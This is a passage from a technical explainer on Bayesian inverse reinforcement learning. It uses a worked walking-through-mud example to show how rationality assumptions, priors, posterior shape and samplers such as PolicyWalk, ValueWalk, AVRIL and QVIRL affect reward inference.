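The starting probability and the transition probabilities do not contain w, so they multiply the numerator of Bayes' theorem and every term of the sum in the denominator by the same amount and cancel. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* proves this as a lemma for any policy that depends only on the current state.

Because of the cancellation, the learner updates its belief using only the person's choice. If a walker on icy ground chooses the dry path but slips into the mud, the slip does not change the belief about w. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching would count that mud cell as if the walker had accepted it.

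The learner still needs the dynamics to compute Q*. If the ice makes a walker on the dry path enter 0.5 mud cells on average, that path is worth −6 − 0.5w, and the two routes tie at w = 4/3 instead of w = 1. The same dry walk is then evidence for a higher w. If the learner doesn't know the dynamics, the transition terms no longer cancel, because each observed transition gives information about T, and T affects the Q-values used to infer w.

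### Three walks at the fork

Suppose the learner considers only four values of w, gives each a prior probability of 0.25, and assumes β = 1. It then sees the walker take the dry route twice and the muddy route once.

| | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a dry walk | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Prior belief | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After one dry walk | 0.048 | 0.201 | 0.355 | 0.396 |
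| After a second dry walk | 0.007 | 0.125 | 0.387 | 0.481 |
| After a muddy walk follows | 0.051 | 0.505 | 0.374 | 0.070 |

We get the third row by multiplying each prior probability by the entry above it and dividing by the total, 0.62. That total is also the probability the learner assigned to a dry walk before seeing one. After the first dry walk, it assigns probability 0.81 to another, so the second changes the belief less. The muddy walk had a probability of only 0.12 by then, and it reverses most of the change from the two dry walks. The order of the walks doesn't affect the final row, because the learner multiplies the factors.

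A dry walk multiplies the odds of w = 3 over w = 1 by 0.982/0.5, or about 2, while a muddy walk multiplies them by 0.018/0.5, or about 1/28, so it takes five dry walks to make up for one muddy one. A walker with w = 1 is indifferent between the routes and takes each half the time, so dry walks are only mild evidence against w = 1, whereas a walker with w = 3 almost never takes the muddy route.

### The same walks with β = 5

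With β = 5, the first two walks lead to much the same belief as before: 0.11 for w = 1, 0.44 each for w = 2 and w = 3, and almost 0 for w = 0. After the muddy walk, the probability of w = 1 rises to 0.9996. The learner now gives w = 3 a probability of about 2 in 100 million, even though 3 might well be the true value.

At β = 5, a walker with w = 2 makes a two-point mistake once in about 22,000 walks, and a walker with w = 3 makes a four-point mistake once in about 500 million. Only a walker with w = 1 could plausibly take both routes, because they are equally good for that walker. The near-certainty therefore comes from the assumed β, since three walks at one fork could never justify that much confidence. If w can take any value, the likelihood of the walks is highest at w = 1 + 0.35/β, which is 1.35 for β = 1 and 1.07 for β = 5. The likelihood depends on w only through β(w − 1), so multiplying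 β by 5 makes the curve one-fifth as wide around w = 1.

For the walker with w = 3 who went around the mud nine times and through it once, the softmax gives sensible results only if β is low enough:

| Assumed β | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.000002 |

In the last row, the single slip outweighs the other nine walks, as it did under the perfect-choice inequalities. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove more generally that when a person's choice is worse than the best one by some gap, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−β·gap). The true reward therefore becomes exponentially less plausible as the assumed β rises. The researchers recommend choosing a lower value when β is uncertain.

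Part of Ghosal and colleagues' argument for this is too strong. They state that when the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is always among the best-fitting ones, whatever β the learner assumes. Their proof leaves out the softmax denominator, and the map gives a counterexample. A perfect walker with w = 2 always goes around the mud, and at β = 1 each of those walks is more likely under w = 3 (0.982) than under w = 2 (0.881). Assuming too low a β therefore also biases the learner, towards weights that are too large, though it leaves the learner much less certain of them after a slip.

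A learner can also treat β as unknown. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* gives β a gamma prior, a distribution over positive numbers, and infers it together with the reward. On the map, a walker with β = 5 is so consistent that it would hardly ever produce a record as mixed as the ten walks. If β = 1 and β = 5 start out equally likely, the walks therefore reduce the probability of β = 5 to about 2 per cent, which removes most of the false certainty.

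### Are the actions independent?

Multiplying the factors assumes that, given w and the current state, each action is independent of the earlier ones. *Showing versus Doing* derives the product by assuming that the person's policy stays the same over time and depends only on the current state. These assumptions make the actions independent given the policy, but independence given w also requires that w determine the policy, which it does when the learner knows β.

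When β is uncertain, multiplying probabilities across actions is valid for each value of β separately, but not for probabilities averaged over β. Take a walker with w = 3 whose β is either 0.1 or 1, with equal odds. The chance of a muddy walk is 21 per cent. After one muddy walk, the chance of another rises to 38 per cent, because the walker's β is now probably 0.1. A learner that multiplied the averages would treat ten mistakes by one careless walker as independent.

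Habit causes a similar error. Starting from the uniform prior with β = 1, ten dry walks bring the probability of w = 3 to 75 per cent and of w = 2 to 25 per cent. But if the walker chose the dry route on the first day and has followed it out of habit since, they have made only one decision, and the probabilities should be 40 and 35 per cent, as after a single dry walk.

People who know that somebody is learning from them may deliberately depart from the model. A parent with w = 2 who wants to teach a child to keep out of the mud will never take the muddy path, although the model expects it 12 per cent of the time, and the learner will again conclude that w is probably 3. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) show that acting as an expert would act alone is in general not the best way to teach such a learner. In their navigation example,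 an ordinary demonstration went to the place with the highest reward and taught the robot little else. A demonstration designed to be instructive visited both places of high reward and improved the robot's estimate of the reward. They conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert demonstrations to communicate better.

Finally, the walks may come from several people. Multiplying the probabilities of everyone's choices together assumes one shared w, so if half the walkers love mud and half hate it, the learner would infer a single walker who is indifferent to it. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) gives each demonstration a separate draw of weights from a Dirichlet process. Each new demonstration either reuses the weights of an earlier one, with a probability that grows with the number already using them, or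 gets new weights from a Gaussian. The learner can therefore sort the demonstrators into types without knowing beforehand how many there are.

### What the prior adds

Ramachandran and Amir discuss four priors, which they apply to each state's reward separately. A uniform prior gives equal probability to every reward between −R_max and R_max. A Gaussian prior, proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), or a Laplace prior, proportional to exp(−|r|/σ), suits problems in which most states have almost no reward. They suggest a Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the range for problems with a goal to reach, because a few states should have high rewards and the rest low ones.

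The table below applies the same shapes to w at β = 1, with σ = 1 for the Gaussian and Laplace priors. For the Beta prior, each value of w gets one quarter of the range from 0 to 3. Each cell lists the probabilities of w = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Prior | Before any walk | After two dry walks | After nine dry walks and one muddy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.01, 0.12, 0.39, 0.48 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.70, 0.28 |
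| Gaussian | 0.57, 0.35, 0.08, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.54, 0.37, 0.04 | 0.00, 0.10, 0.87, 0.03 |
| Laplace | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.05, 0.35, 0.41, 0.19 | 0.00, 0.06, 0.82, 0.12 |
| Beta | 0.33, 0.17, 0.17, 0.33 | 0.01, 0.08, 0.26, 0.65 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.55, 0.44 |

After two walks, the most probable value of w is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the prior. After ten walks, w = 2 is the most probable under all four priors, though the probability of w = 3 still varies between them by a factor of fifteen. We can express a prior's strength as a number of walks. Each dry walk raises the odds of w = 3 over w = 2 by only 11 per cent, so w = 3 becomes more probable than w = 2 after 23 dry walks in a row under the Gaussian prior and after 10 under the Laplace prior. The Gaussian prior penalises large weights much more heavily because its penalty depends on the square of the weight.

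Ramachandran and Amir also offer a prior without limits, P(R) = 1 for every reward, for designers who don't want to choose R_max, but it is risky. After only dry walks, the likelihood on the map approaches 1 as w grows, so the area under the curve is infinite and no posterior exists. A single muddy walk would make the area finite. But if every state has its own free reward, no posterior exists however much data there is, because adding the same constant to all the rewards leaves every choice probability unchanged. Even a bounded uniform prior isn't fully neutral, since equal probability for all weights does not mean equal probability for all behaviours.

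To get a single answer, a learner can take the most probable reward, called the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, and some older algorithms do this implicitly. The MAP estimate maximises the log-likelihood plus the log of the prior. With a Laplace prior, the second term is a penalty proportional to Σ|R|, which Ng and Russell's linear program used to keep rewards small. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the person's policy is optimal and fully known, the program returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior, so the penalty amounts to an assumption that small rewards are more likely. Choi and Kim show that several other algorithms also compute MAP estimates, each with its own likelihood and either a uniform or a Gaussian prior.

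A good prior can make the inferred weights more accurate without reliably improving the learner's policy. Choi and Kim ran the 2007 algorithm on grids of 24 by 24 and 32 by 32 cells, with up to 256 unknown weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution. When they replaced the uniform prior with that same Gaussian, the distance between the inferred and true weights fell by about three quarters in all four settings. The resulting policies improved in two settings and got worse in the other two, probably because many of the weights hardly affected the demonstrated behaviour. A Gaussian prior keeps such weights small, which makes the estimate more accurate but barely changes what the learner does.

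### One peak or several

The posterior's shape affects how easy it is to search or summarise. If its logarithm is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, the posterior cannot have two separate peaks, so a program that keeps moving uphill will find the highest point.

The trajectory-level maximum entropy model has this property when every action has a certain result. The log-likelihood of a path ξ with feature totals f(ξ) is

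log P(ξ | w) = w·f(ξ) − log Σ exp(w·f(ζ)),

where the sum runs over all possible paths ζ. The first term is linear in w. The second is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is always convex, and a linear function minus a convex one is concave. Ziebart and colleagues give the slope as the observed feature totals minus those the model expects, so at the peak the two match. Uniform, Gaussian and Laplace priors have concave logarithms too and preserve the single peak. The Beta prior, with its high ends, may not.

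For the softmax over Q*, the log-likelihood of one action is

log P(a | s, w) = β·Q*(s,a;w) − log Σ exp(β·Q*(s,a′;w)).

The first term may now be nonlinear in w. The expected reward of a fixed plan is linear in w, but Q* takes the best of all plans, and the maximum of several linear functions is convex. Choi and Kim prove that Q* is convex and conclude that following the slope may lead only to a local optimum. The log-likelihood is one convex function minus another, so it need not be concave. It is still concave on the two-route map, because there are no choices after the fork and both Q-values are therefore linear. Concavity can fail only when the person has a later decision to make.

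Suppose a walker can turn left along a level path with a total reward of 0, or turn right towards a second fork. There one path climbs by one metre and the other descends by one metre, and w is the reward per metre climbed. Turning right is worth the better of w and −w, which is |w|. The learner records two walks, both to the right, the first uphill and the second downhill. With β = 1, the softmax over Q* gives the two walks together a log-likelihood of

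−2·log(1 + exp(−|w|)) − log(1 + exp(−2w)) − log(1 + exp(2w)).

This has peaks at w ≈ 0.42 and w ≈ −0.42 and a dip at w = 0. Someone who turns right twice probably likes either climbing or descending, but the two walks don't show which. The trajectory model compares the three complete paths instead. For the same walks, it gives −2·log(1 + e^w + e^(−w)), which has a single peak at w = 0.

The dip comes from an upward jump in the slope. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the slope as β times the difference between the chosen action's feature expectations and their average over all actions, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. As w passes from negative to positive, the best plan after turning right switches from descending to climbing. The feature expectation of turning right then jumps from −1 to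 +1, so the slope jumps upwards too, which cannot happen in a concave function.

The maximum causal entropy model lies between the other two. With β = 1 and no discounting, the log probability of each action is

w·φ(s_t,a_t) + E[V_soft(s_{t+1})] − V_soft(s_t).

If outcomes are certain, the expected value of the next state equals its actual value, so it cancels with the −V_soft term of the following step. Summing over a whole demonstration leaves w·f − V_soft(s_1), which is again linear minus convex. If outcomes are random, each step leaves the difference between the expected and actual value of the next state, which measures how lucky the person was. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this remainder averages to zero over unlimited demonstrations but can prevent concavity in any finite set. They analyse an alternative objective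 that omits the remainder and keeps a single peak.

### Planning with the average reward

A learner that has to act needs one policy, even though its posterior covers many possible rewards. Ramachandran and Amir show that the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward has the lowest expected loss. The loss of a policy π in a state s is the value an optimal policy would achieve there minus the value π achieves, both measured with the true reward.

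The proof relies only on value being linear in the reward weights. For a fixed policy π, the value V^π(s;w) equals w·μ(π), with μ(π) counted from state s. Its average over the posterior is therefore E[w]·μ(π), which is the value of π under the mean weights. The optimal policy for the mean weights maximises this value in every state at once. It also minimises the expected loss, E[V*(s;w)] − E[V^π(s;w)], because the first term is the same for every policy.

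After the three walks at β = 1, the mean of w is 1.46. The muddy route is then worth −6.93 on average and the dry route −6, so the learner goes around the mud. The dry route has an expected loss of 0.10, compared with 1.03 for the muddy route, and all of that 0.10 comes from the small chance that w = 0. Using only the most probable value, w = 1, the learner could not have chosen between the routes because they would be worth the same.

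This learner also does better than the walker, who sometimes takes the muddy route by mistake. In the simulations in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, the learned policies also earned more than the imperfect demonstrators, measured by the demonstrators' own rewards.

Ramachandran and Amir claim more than their argument proves. They combine the losses of all the states into one number with a p-norm, (Σ loss^p)^(1/p), and state the theorem for every p. The proof covers p = 1, where the norm is a plain sum. For larger p the statement can fail. Take two separate forks and two equally likely reward functions, with these losses:

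| Choice | Loss under the first reward | Loss under the second reward |
|---|---|---|
| First fork, left | 1 | 0 |
| First fork, right | 0 | 1.1 |
| Second fork, left | 1.1 | 0 |
| Second fork, right | 0 | 1 |

A planner that uses the mean goes left at the first fork and right at the second, for a combined loss of 1 whichever reward is true. With p = 2, going left at both forks gives a combined loss of √(1² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.49 under the first reward and 0 under the second. The average is 0.74, so going left at both forks is better.

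The theorem also does not account for risk. Suppose the same learner, with its mean of 1.46, must choose on a new map between 10 dry steps, worth −10, and 4 steps through mud, worth −4 − 4w. The muddy path averages −9.85, so the learner takes it. However, there is a 44 per cent chance that this is the worse choice, and if w = 3 the total is −16, so a cautious designer might prefer the certain −10. As *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) points out, maximising the expected reward gives the same plan as being certain that the weights equal their means.

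Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that planning with the mean is optimal in a deployment phase, when the learner acts alone and receives no more evidence about the reward. If the learner could still watch the person or ask a question, it might do better to wait before entering the mud.

Choi and Kim object to the posterior mean for another reason: the policy that is optimal for it can differ from the demonstrated one. In their example, five states form a chain. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and otherwise left, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between, and the best policy takes the first action everywhere. The learner sees the best action for every state and must estimate only the two end rewards. Even with Gaussian priors centred on the true values, the policy that is optimal for the posterior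 mean takes the wrong action in the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, it takes the wrong action in two states. The MAP estimate leads to the demonstrated policy in both cases.

The example does not contradict the theorem. The posterior still includes rewards under which some of the observed actions were slips, and the mean takes those rewards into account, as it should if the person does slip. The experiments are stronger evidence against the mean. With the correct Gaussian prior, the MAP policies lost less value than the posterior-mean policies in all four grid settings where Choi and Kim could run both. In a simulated car race, the expert needed about 20 steps to reach the goal, the MAP policy 25 and the posterior-mean policy 33. But if the prior and the choice model are right and the mean is exact, no other estimate can have a lower expected loss, so the experiments must have departed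 from these conditions. The grid experts chose perfectly, while the learner allowed for mistakes, and the posterior mean came from a slow sampling program that may not have run long enough. The results are more a reason to distrust the posterior mean as people compute it in practice than to distrust the exact mean.

When the assumptions hold, the posterior is well calibrated. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) generated 100 random 8-by-8 grids with Gaussian rewards and simulated five short Boltzmann-rational demonstrations in each. They approximated the exact posterior by sampling, and the resulting 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 89 per cent of the states. Planning with the posterior mean scored 75 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100, although the demonstrations covered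 at most 25 of the 64 cells.

### The 2007 experiments

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, whose rewards they drew from Gaussian distributions. The demonstrations came from two kinds of simulated agent. One learned its policy by trial and error until it was reasonably close to optimal, and the other planned slightly fewer steps ahead than the problem required. The method assumed Boltzmann-rational agents and a uniform prior over rewards, so both its model of the agents and its prior were wrong.

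They compared the posterior mean with Ng and Russell's algorithm on the distance between the inferred and true rewards and on the policy loss summed over states. The Bayesian method had clearly lower losses on both measures, for both kinds of agent. It used a wrong prior and a wrong choice model, so this is some evidence that it tolerates moderate errors in its assumptions. But Ng and Russell's algorithm was a weak baseline, because it assumes the observed behaviour is optimal and both agents were imperfect by design. The paper presents the results as curves without error bars, and tests on simulated agents cannot establish how well the method would work with people.

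The researchers also checked the whole posterior. For a problem with 16 states, they collected randomly generated rewards that had led the agent to produce the same trajectory, and plotted them beside samples from the computed posterior. The two sets of points looked very similar for the pair of states shown.

The last experiment tested whether knowledge of a problem can improve the prior. In simple adventure games, an agent explored a dungeon for treasure while avoiding guards and traps. The state recorded its position and facts such as whether a door was locked. States that differ in only one such fact usually have similar rewards. For example, a locked door no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. Ramachandran and Amir expressed this with an Ising prior, a formula from the physics of magnets in which the probability of a set of rewards depends on the products of neighbouring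 rewards. It recovered the rewards better than the uniform and Gaussian priors, which treat the states as unrelated. The researchers had built the games from a database of common-sense knowledge instead of drawing the rewards from the Ising formula, so the Ising prior was not guaranteed to fit them.

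## How the posterior is computed

On the two-route map, the learner could score a value of w with one line of arithmetic, because each route had a formula for its Q-value. Most problems have no such formula. To score a candidate reward, the learner needs Q* for every action available at each recorded step, including those the person did not take, so it has to solve the planning problem separately for each candidate. Value iteration, a standard method, starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state and action. Each of these sweeps multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so reducing the error a thousandfold can take 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99.

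There are also too many candidates to list. A table with four values per weight, like the one for the three walks, would need more than four billion entries for 16 weights. Programs therefore draw a sample of rewards from the posterior, or fit a simpler distribution to it. Sampling alone still requires planning. The 2026 sampler in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* infers 16 weights per type of demonstrator on a grid of only 100 cells, and runs 100 Bellman sweeps each time it scores a set of weights. With 20 short demonstrations, 500 rounds of sampling took 134 seconds. Dividing a shorter run among eight parallel processes cut the time from 41 seconds to 9, but the program then no longer grouped the demonstrators correctly.

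### PolicyWalk

The first sampler for this problem was PolicyWalk, from Ramachandran and Amir. It belongs to a family of methods called Markov chain Monte Carlo, which wander through the possible answers at random and spend more time where the posterior is high. PolicyWalk gives each state its own reward and moves between points on a grid with spacing δ:

1. Pick a starting reward R at random and find its optimal policy π.
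2. Pick one of the neighbouring rewards, R̃, at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of π under R̃.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one π takes, update the policy by policy iteration, which switches to better actions until there are none left.
5. Move to R̃ with probability min{1, P(R̃ | D)/P(R | D)}, and otherwise stay at R. Return to step 2.

Step 5 uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the sampler never has to compute P(D). In the map example, suppose the demonstrations are two dry walks and one muddy one, and the chain is at w = 2 and can move to 1 or 3. It always accepts a proposal of w = 1, which is more probable than w = 2. It accepts a proposal of w = 3 19 per cent of the time, which is the ratio of the posterior probability of w = 3 (0.070) to that of w = 2 (0.374). In the long run, the chain spends half its time at w = 1 and 7 per cent at w = 3, matching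 the posterior. The average of all the rewards it visits estimates the posterior mean.

Steps 3 and 4 reduce computation. While the policy stays the same, its values are a linear function of the rewards, so the program can score a new reward without planning from scratch. On the map, the best route changes only when w crosses 1. In larger problems, a small change to the reward usually leaves most of the policy intact, and a few steps of policy iteration are enough to correct the rest. But small changes make each sample similar to the last, so the chain may need many samples.

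### What the rapid-mixing proof establishes

A chain mixes rapidly if the number of steps it needs to get close to the posterior grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Ramachandran and Amir state that PolicyWalk mixes rapidly under a uniform prior, needing on the order of N² steps for N states, if the largest possible reward R_max shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

Their proof relies on a 1993 lemma by Applegate and Kannan about chains on a cube. Let f be the logarithm of the density, and suppose that it changes by at most L per unit of distance and falls short of being concave by at most b. The chain then gets within ε of its target in a number of steps of order

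N² · R_max² · L² · e^(2b) · log(1/ε).

The bound depends strongly on b, which appears in an exponent. Ramachandran and Amir take f to be β times the sum of Q*(s,a) over the N recorded actions. Every Q-value lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ). The value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards and at most 2βN·R_max/(1 − γ) below f, so b can be set to this maximum gap. When R_max is proportional to 1/N, b stays constant as N grows, and the bound is polynomial.

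However, this f leaves out the softmax denominators, which depend on the reward. It is therefore not the logarithm of the posterior, and the proof as written applies to a different distribution. The proof also counts one term per state, but the sum has one term per recorded action.

Both gaps can be closed. With k available actions, the log probability of each is within 2βR_max/(1 − γ) of −log k. For n recorded actions, the true log-posterior therefore varies by at most 4βn·R_max/(1 − γ), so it can fall short of concavity by at most that amount. The chain still mixes in polynomial time if n·R_max stays bounded.

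The repaired argument works only because the demonstrations carry so little information about the rewards. With N = 1,000 states, R_max = 1/1,000, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the values of any two actions in a state differ by at most 0.02 points, so a person choosing between two actions takes the better one at most 50.5 per cent of the time. Ramachandran and Amir say that the limit on R_max is not really a restriction, because the rewards can be rescaled after computing the mean. But choices depend on β times the reward, so shrinking the rewards without raising β describes a much more random person. If β rises to compensate, b grows in proportion to N and the bound becomes exponential in N. Even in the favourable case, the original proof gives b = 20, and the supposedly constant factor e^(2b) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. This is only an upper bound, and the chain may be far quicker in practice.

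A chain can also be slow to explore the posterior. In the earlier example of a walker who turned right twice, once to climb and once to descend, the posterior had peaks at w ≈ 0.42 and w ≈ −0.42. After 50 such pairs of walks, the density at the dip between the peaks is about 28,000 times lower than at the peaks. A chain with short steps would stay on one side for a very long time, and its samples would strongly suggest that the walker likes climbing, or likes descending, depending on where the chain started.

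### From Q-values back to rewards

One way to reduce the computation is to estimate a single set of reward weights instead of the full posterior. Choi and Kim's maximum a posteriori method climbs to a single peak of the posterior, which takes far fewer evaluations than sampling. However, each step still requires planning, and the result includes no measure of uncertainty. In 2012 Michini and How kept the sampling but focused it on the states most relevant to the demonstrations.

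Later methods gained more by turning the calculation round. The Bellman equation, solved for the reward, is

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ·E[max Q*(s′,a′)].

Computing Q-values from rewards requires solving the Bellman equation for every state and action at once, which is why value iteration needs so many sweeps. Recovering rewards from Q-values takes only one subtraction per state and action. Suppose the successive Q-values along the muddy path are −8, −7, −4 and −1, with γ = 1. Subtracting the next Q-value from each one, with 0 after the last, gives rewards of −1, −3, −3 and −1, so w = 2. A learner can therefore propose Q-values instead of rewards, use them directly in the softmax to compute the likelihood, and convert them to rewards to evaluate the prior.

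Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) built a sampler called ValueWalk on this idea in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. To convert the prior over rewards into a density over Q-values, they multiply it by a determinant that accounts for how the conversion stretches the space. For instance, if a state loops back to itself forever and γ = 0.9, its Q-value is ten times its reward, so the density over Q-values must be a tenth as high. They found that leaving out the determinant made little difference in practice. Replacing the hard maximum with a soft one makes the calculation easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to propose distant but still plausible points.

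Computing rewards from sampled Q-values works less well when the reward is linear. With 16 weights, most sets of Q-values correspond to no w, so a sampler that moves freely through Q-values almost immediately reaches ones that no linear reward could produce. ValueWalk and its successor instead let the reward differ for every state and action, and rely on the prior to make rewards alike in similar situations. A sampler over a few weights still has to plan to find the Q-values for each w.

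AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar introduced in 2021, had already worked with Q-values and rewards together, but without sampling. It uses variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters until one of them comes close to the posterior. One neural network gives a mean and variance for each reward, and another gives a single estimate of each Q-value. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, write its objective as a sum over recorded transitions of

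log P(a | s) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ·log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′)).

Here q is the learner's distribution over the reward of that action, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. Cai and Yuan (2026) point out in *X-KD* that the first term does not depend on the reward. Only the third term connects the two networks, by favouring rewards that agree with the Q-values.

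The spread of q therefore depends more on the designer's λ than on the evidence. With a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and Q-values that imply a reward of 0, the objective is highest when the variance of q is 1 − λ, however often the person has taken that action. In tests by Bajgar and colleagues, AVRIL returned the prior when λ was low, and its distribution collapsed towards a single point when λ was high. Because AVRIL keeps only one estimate of Q*, it also does not account for uncertainty about which policy is optimal.

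### How QVIRL works

Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, puts the distribution directly on the Q-values. For each state-action pair, a neural network produces a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding, which is a list of numbers describing the pair. Pairs with similar embeddings get strongly correlated Q-values. Together, the means, standard deviations and correlations define a joint Gaussian distribution over any set of Q-values.

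The correlations matter because choices depend only on differences between Q-values. Suppose a learner's estimate of each route's Q-value at the fork has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the Q-values has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.9 points. The errors might be this correlated when most of the uncertainty is about the way home after the routes rejoin.

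From these Gaussians the program needs a distribution over rewards and a likelihood, and neither has an exact formula.

The maximum in the Bellman equation makes the reward distribution hard to compute, because the largest of several Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses Clark's 1961 method, which gives the exact mean and variance of the larger of two Gaussians. For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the larger has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. QVIRL then replaces the larger value with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, takes the maximum of this Gaussian and the next action's Q-value, and repeats this until every action is included. The reward is then a weighted difference of Gaussians, so it is also Gaussian. Using only the action with the highest mean Q-value also worked well in most cases.

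For the likelihood, the program must average the softmax over all plausible Q-values. It uses the approximation

P(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ exp(−β(μ_a − μ_a′) / √(1 + 3β²v/π²)),

where μ is a mean Q-value, v is the variance of the difference between actions a and a′, and the sum includes a itself. Doubt pulls the probabilities towards even odds. If the dry route is better by 4 points and β = 1, a learner that is certain of this expects a dry walk with probability 0.98. With the independent errors above, the figure falls to 0.90, and with the correlated ones to 0.97.

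Training adjusts the network to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions plus the divergence between the reward distribution and the prior. This resembles the standard variational objective, which averages the log-likelihood over the learner's beliefs, but QVIRL averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm, separately for each action.

The change can keep a learner uncertain when it should not be. The learner that considers w = 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally likely expects a dry walk with probability 0.62. If the walker then takes the dry route in 620 walks out of 1,000, Bayes' theorem would make it practically certain that w = 1. A loss of this kind is instead lowest when the learner keeps its prior, because the prior already predicts the observed share and moving away from it would only add a penalty. QVIRL uses Gaussians over Q-values instead of four values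 of w, but its loss has the same weakness, which should show most when people face the same choice many times.

### How well it approximates the posterior

Bajgar and colleagues used the 100 random 8-by-8 grids described earlier, each with five demonstrations of five steps from a simulated person with β = 2. They treated 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid as the true posterior. For AVRIL, they chose the λ whose results came closest to ValueWalk's samples on ten separate grids, which gave AVRIL a slight advantage.

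| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance of predicted choices from ValueWalk's (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

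Returns use the same 0-to-100 scale as before, so AVRIL's negative score means its policy did worse than acting at random. AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow and missed the true reward almost half the time.

Coverage alone is weak evidence for QVIRL, however. A learner that ignored the demonstrations and kept the prior would also cover 90 per cent of the true rewards if those rewards came from that prior. The return of 70.8 is better evidence, because a learner could not get it without learning from the demonstrations. QVIRL's predicted choices were only slightly closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's were. QVIRL also seems less accurate about unlikely rewards. When each method planned for the worst tenth of cases, QVIRL's policy scored 49.7 in those cases and ValueWalk's scored 62.1, with both judged by ValueWalk's samples. The tests used only 25 recorded actions per grid, so they could not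 show whether QVIRL's uncertainty shrinks as it should with more demonstrations.

On larger problems there is no exact posterior to compare with. In a simulated lunar landing and a highway driving task, QVIRL reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods and varied less between runs. The other methods caught up with 15 demonstrations in the lunar landing and 3 in the driving task. Bajgar and colleagues then trained each method on 20 demonstrations of two Atari games, using only the screen pixels. The demonstrations came from a program that chose its actions by the Boltzmann-rational rule.

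| Method | Pong, score | Pong, log-likelihood | Space Invaders, score | Space Invaders, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | −14.81 | 597 ± 48 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | −12.43 | 740 ± 31 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | −8.79 | 658 ± 34 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | −2.09 | 701 ± 42 | −5.19 |

IQ-Learn is a strong imitation method that learns a single set of Q-values rather than a distribution. QVIRL's scores are within the margin of error of IQ-Learn's in both Pong and Space Invaders. Behaviour cloning did nearly as well in Pong, where the game stayed the same between training and test, but fell further behind in Space Invaders.

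The log-likelihoods measure how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions in recordings not used to train it. QVIRL did best by a wide margin, partly because averaging over its uncertainty makes confident mistakes less likely. Its predictions may still have been poor. Both games normally offer six actions, so a uniform guess has a log-likelihood of −1.79, which is better than every method's score if the figures in the table are averages per action.

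These results show that Bayesian reward inference can now run on images without losing much performance, but they are weaker evidence that its uncertainty estimates are right. In continuous problems, the program can compare the reward distribution with the prior only at a sample of situations. The designer must therefore choose how much weight that comparison gets, whereas on the small grids Bayes' theorem sets the balance between evidence and prior. The program also learns its uncertainty estimates only where it has data, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding recordings from outside the demonstrations.

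### Language models

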